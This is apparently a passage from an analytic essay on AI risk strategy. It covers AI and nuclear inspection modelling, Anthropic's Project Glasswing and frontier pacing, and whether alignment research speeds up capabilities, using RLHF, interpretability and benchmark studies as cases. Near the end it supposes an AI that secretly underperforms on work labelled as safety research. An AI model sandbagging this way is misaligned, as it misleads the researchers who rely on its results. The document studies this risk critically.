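If delay is so difficult, it may be better to concentrate on speeding up protection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) tests this approach in a model of states that try to build nuclear weapons in secret. AI could replace some of the skilled people a secret programme needs. It could also help inspectors, for instance by analysing satellite images, but governments and international bodies adopt new detection methods slowly and usually after a crisis.

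The model gives the states an evasion score, P, and the inspectors a detection score, D. Today P is 20 and D is 50. Evasion improves along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, which stands for physical limits such as the need for nuclear material:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on AI. In the slow case evasion at first doubles every three years, in the middle case every 25 months, and in the fast case every seven months. Detection improves in steps. With ordinary upgrades it rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Under a large detection programme it rises by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 more in each of years 3 and 6. The chance that an attempt escapes detection is

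0.9 / (1 + e^(−k(P − D)))

where k is 0.4 with ordinary upgrades and 0.6 under the programme. The 0.9 reflects an assumption that inspectors always have at least a 10% chance of success. Secret attempts begin at a rate of 0.05 a year, on the assumption that about ten capable states each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting one.

| Initial doubling time of evasion | Evasion overtakes detection, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years | Evasion overtakes detection, large programme | Undetected attempts in ten years |
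|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | Year 10.3 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | Year 7.2 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | Year 1.4 | 0.39 |

The risk figures are expected numbers of undetected attempts, not probabilities. An expected 0.39 attempts means a 32% chance of at least one. Each figure is close to 0.045 (0.05 × 0.9) times the number of years in the decade when evasion is ahead, so the programme helps by delaying when evasion takes the lead. The delay is four years in the slow case but only about four months in the fast case, where evasion is already ahead before the second and third upgrades arrive. Once evasion is ahead, adding points to detection helps little unless it nearly closes the gap. By year 3 of the fast case, evasion is at 105, while even the finished programme brings detection only to 82.

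The reassuring 0.00 also depends on stopping the count at the end of the decade. Allison and Herzog treat detection as staying ahead of evasion indefinitely in the slow case, but by their own equation evasion overtakes it about four months after the decade ends, so the programme only delays that point there too.

In a second version, more states make attempts once evasion is far ahead. The expected number in the fast case then rises to 1.44 without the programme and 0.90 with it. Detection is more useful in this version because fewer states try when the gap is smaller, even if inspectors seldom catch those that do. Allison and Herzog still conclude that when evasion grows this fast, governments would gain more by restricting the technology that helps evaders, or by reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

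Allison and Herzog chose their abstract scores for plausibility, so their results are not forecasts. The fast case takes its growth rate from the pace of AI in general, and secret weapons programmes may improve much more slowly. But the reason for the falling returns does not depend on the exact numbers. A defence that improves in occasional steps can keep up with a danger that grows slowly, but a fast-growing danger has to be slowed as well.

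### Giving defenders a head start: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations rather than releasing it to everyone, so that they could secure important software first. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported in June that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws.

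Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of the results. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger by early November, of which only 217 were marked "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had been told of 4,866 flaws besides the 217 fixed ones. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew of.

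AI has made it much easier to search for software flaws, but not to deal with them. Someone has to check that a flaw is real, a maintainer has to write and test a repair, and users have to install it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human checking as the limiting step. By October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The new service offers free scans to projects that ask for them, but VulnCheck objects that it leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports. Anthropic also gave more defenders access to its hacking models in October, but Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still saw repair as the real bottleneck.

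However, the ledger understates what Glasswing has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German website, points out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the ledger doesn't include it. The result can also be very different when the finder controls the software. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of these may be minor, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 217.

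Glasswing shows that a company can decide who gets a dangerous capability first, though it relies on the kind of trusted lab that Buterin doesn't want to depend on. Finding a flaw first protects people only if someone repairs it before attackers have a similar model. Searching for more flaws will do little for open-source software until somebody pays for more checking and repair.

### Slowing one company's AI

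In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. This is close to Bostrom's principle, with a developer applying it to its own product. In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first.

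Anthropic had by then delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

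The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days from the six-week postponement, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic lost much less than six weeks of progress because research continued while the training run was on hold.

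Lifland estimated how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

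The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, research continues at the old speed, so the time lost is

w × (1 − 1/s)

A 60-day wait delays research by about 5 days if the new model would speed it up by 10%, and by 30 days if the model would double its speed. A waiting period slows progress more when AI is accelerating research more, which is when slowing it is most useful. The delays add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

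Critics think this is far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from loss of control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

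Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal rule would remove some of that pressure by binding American rivals equally. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day rule would use up a good part of that lead, but probably not all.

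Besides delaying capabilities research, the wait gives safety and security staff two weeks with the new model before their capabilities colleagues can use it. The restriction covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, and Parekh confirms that safety and security staff may use the model from the start. How much they gain depends on how good the model is at safety research and on whether Anthropic can tell the two kinds of research apart.

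## Does alignment research speed up dangerous capabilities too?

Safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research because the same project can be both. A method that makes an AI follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a discovery about how a model works inside can help someone design a more capable one. An advance in AI capabilities caused by safety research is called a capabilities externality. If these externalities are large enough, alignment research speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it speeds up protection against them.

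### When a project does more good than harm

Suppose the alignment field is on course to be ready in 120 months, but dangerous AI will arrive in 108, so the field will be 12 months late. A new project saves the field s months of work but brings dangerous AI forward by c months. Everyone else who works on safety loses those c months, so the field will now be 12 − s + c months late. The project helps only if s is greater than c.

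A project that saves three months of safety work but brings dangerous AI forward by half a month cuts a 12-month shortfall to 9.5 months. A project that saves one month but brings dangerous AI forward by two raises the same shortfall to 13 months, even though it advances safety.

The test is stricter than it looks because s counts months of the whole field's work. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), a forum post, estimates that there are roughly 300 alignment researchers. At that size, an average team of three adds 1% to the field's output in a year, or a little under four days of everyone's work. The team does harm if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than that. If alignment needs a long series of insights that must come in order, as Yudkowsky argued, hiring more people won't make up for lost months.

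Nobody can observe c or s. To measure c, someone would have to rerun history without the project and see when dangerous AI arrived. Measuring s would take the same experiment, and s also depends on which approach to alignment eventually works, since even an excellent result saves no time if its approach fails. The same forum post compares research to a strategy game in which each technology unlocks others, so the value of a discovery depends on what it leads to and what the other players do with it.

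### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages rather than to do what a user wants, and it often gave false information or failed to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

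The method has three steps. First, people write examples of good answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Finally, the language model answers many more requests, and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

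Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where every fact should have come from the user's request, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%. The small model almost certainly didn't contain more knowledge than the large one, but it was much better at doing what people asked. This progress on alignment also improved the model more, in the raters' judgment, than making it over 100 times larger did.

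Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had always expected simple RLHF to run into problems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of a very capable AI's actions. But he thought researchers had to build the basic method before they could study its failures or interest anyone in better methods. Some of those methods, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

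Christiano also thought the harm was small. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. Holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by a more abrupt jump. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days", and that a week lost in 2018 mattered little because so few people were then working to reduce the risk.

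Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published this, replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. Habryka said ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

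Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differed less than their rhetoric suggested. Christiano guessed that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT sped it up by 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes c at least one or two months. They never settled how well a chatbot would have done without RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked it and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

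Another commenter in the same discussion argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right that the dilemma fails, but his reply also limits his own defence, because if RLHF would have arrived a year later without him, his work did less good as well as less harm. Habryka complained that RLHF researchers had argued both that their work made a difference and that others would have done it anyway.

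The two effects needn't shrink equally, though. Researchers could learn from RLHF in 2018, when nobody could yet make much money from it. Christiano's case depends on how much they learned. He conceded that he had expected the more advanced methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

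*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short post on the same forum, also focuses its criticism on s. It treats RLHF as both alignment and capabilities research, but argues that it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a chatbot and not much with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. This seems to me the better criticism, because a method that saved the field a year would justify speeding up capabilities by even Habryka's higher estimate, while one that only made chatbots polite wouldn't justify a few days.

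### Interpretability and the design of new models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. One early finding was "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model continue a later "Ada" with "Lovelace".

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu and colleagues used tests based on this ability to study state space models, which process long texts with less computation than standard transformers. The models were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing them with later ones, so the team designed a new component, H3, to do both. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, lists two capabilities papers that cited the induction heads work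 as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed that it was.

Interpretability findings can reach people who design more capable models, but that doesn't show they have brought dangerous AI closer. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, because clever designs tend to lose their advantage as models grow. That is less clear now. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-designed Mamba, which builds on H3, and companies including IBM and Nvidia have released models that combine Mamba with transformer components. But those aren't the leading models, and H3's designers might have found the weakness it addresses without any work on induction heads.

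Some researchers cite such spin-offs in the field's defence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, answers doubts about whether interpretability is useful by noting that close study of transformers' attention mechanism has led to many fundamental improvements. Hobbhahn and Chan expect better tools to help both alignment and capabilities, so the lack of harm so far may only mean that the tools are still weak. They add that a few findings probably account for most of the effect, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless too.

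### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether benchmarks described as measuring safety really measure general capability. The title refers to the practice of presenting capabilities progress as safety progress.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted more merely because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. The scores are B × PC₁, where B is the table of rescaled results, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

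Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
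|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

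Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company can raise its scores on those just by training a larger model, so a high score is poor evidence that it did extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers leave the problems these benchmarks measure to improve with scale and work on ones that would otherwise persist or get worse.

That advice concerns s more than c. The correlations show whether greater capability improves a safety score, whereas a capabilities externality is the effect of safety work on capability. The capabilities score can miss the effect that worried Habryka. RLHF made GPT-3 far more attractive to users, but at first it also made the model slightly worse at several standard tests, including HellaSwag, one of the 12 in the score. Judged by that test alone, RLHF would have appeared to have no capabilities externality.

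Later studies support separating safety from capability but make low correlations harder to interpret. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured whether models lie under pressure separately from whether their beliefs are accurate, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared capability with a measure of misaligned behaviour and found a correlation of moderate size (0.45) among the first 21 models but only 0.07 among 19 added later. A benchmark's correlation with capability can therefore depend on which models are tested.

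A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests of the same concept usually rank models similarly, while different tests of refusal, or of bias, often rank them differently. The study doesn't attribute this to poor design, since a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. But a company could choose whichever test its model scores best on.

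### Choosing safer projects

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should choose work that does little to advance AI capabilities as a side effect. Researchers can sometimes do this by splitting a goal into parts. For example, making an AI truthful combines accuracy, which is a capability, with honesty and calibration, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. A safety researcher can work on honesty and calibration and leave accuracy to others.

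How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capabilities also depends on the measure it uses. The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In the *Safetywashing* tests, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge exam. Calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

A drawback of this approach is that the safest-looking project may not be the most useful. Christiano has argued that ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities are better than one unit of safety with none. If the units are months, the first project gains the field a net nine months and the second gains it one, so researchers should maximize the difference between safety and capabilities progress rather than minimize capabilities progress. Christiano also objects that honest and reliable AI is easier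 to sell, so even carefully chosen safety work advances capabilities somewhat. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this but consider the effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly.

How strict alignment researchers should be about avoiding work that advances capabilities depends on how much they add to a very large industry. Christiano estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* warns against relying on such averages. AI workers may outnumber alignment researchers by a thousand to one, but a leading machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, most of which had little to do with very advanced AI. The post's rough guess is that an alignment researcher working on robustness has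 only about ten real competitors. RLHF is consistent with this, since people worried about alignment developed it before anyone did so for profit.

### Publishing selectively

Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that researchers decide how widely to share each result. Researchers would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work for everyone. Posting on a forum where most readers care about alignment shares work more widely than a private document but less widely than a major conference. Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution when in doubt, because nobody can take back an idea once it is on the internet.

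Secrecy slows alignment research too, because other researchers can't correct or build on work they haven't seen. It also shuts out newcomers without the right contacts, and young researchers need publications to get jobs and funding. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan include, thinks that researchers whose results would do harm if published should probably have worked on something else. He would rather see a large, open field than one paralysed by worry about indirect effects.

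*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the effect of a safety result depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A safety team inside an AI company can keep a finding from rivals and still share it with the colleagues best placed to build a stronger model. Selective publication therefore protects against that use only if the company also limits what its own capabilities researchers see.

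### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of both kinds of research, which makes it possible to speed up one more than the other. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. One reason to expect this is that AI can learn more easily from tasks with checkable answers, such as making a program run faster, than from judging whether an argument about a future AI's motives is sound.

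Some researchers therefore want to improve the skills that alignment needs most, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* (2026) objects that AI development needs many of the same skills. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers and helped lead to today's reasoning models. If better philosophical reasoning brings dangerous AI forward, people negotiating a pause or building ways to verify one will have less time, and AI can't easily do their work for them. The post also argues that skill may not be what's missing, since nobody should hand alignment research to an AI they can't trust.

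One researcher who works on AI and philosophy replied that training on one subject usually doesn't help much with others. AI companies already spend so much on coding and mathematics that a small project on philosophy would add little there. The researcher saw a more serious danger in skills that companies aren't already training, such as finding flaws in the systems that keep an AI under control, because a small project could improve those skills a lot. This usefully refines the s and c test by considering how much a project adds to a dangerous capability beyond what others are already doing.

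An AI could also be worse at safety research for reasons other than lack of skill. For example, its training might lead it to do poorer work on anything described as safety research. Such a model might complete 16% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as capabilities research, but only 10% of matched tasks when the instructions describe them as safety research.

Such a gap could make alignment research finish too late. Suppose that without AI help, alignment would be ready in 20 months and dangerous AI would arrive in 24. If AI adds twice as much capabilities research as people do, the pace triples and dangerous AI arrives in 8 months. If AI helps alignment equally, alignment is ready in 6.7 months, still in time. But if AI contributes only 10/16 as much to alignment, the pace there rises by a factor of 2.25 instead of 3, and alignment takes 8.9 months, nearly a month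 too long. These numbers are invented, and completing coding tasks isn't the same as making research progress, so the example doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

An AI that did worse work without giving any sign of it would do more harm than one that openly refused. Researchers who trusted its results might abandon a good idea because the AI appeared to try it and fail. If the AI openly refused, they could do the work themselves or give it to another model.
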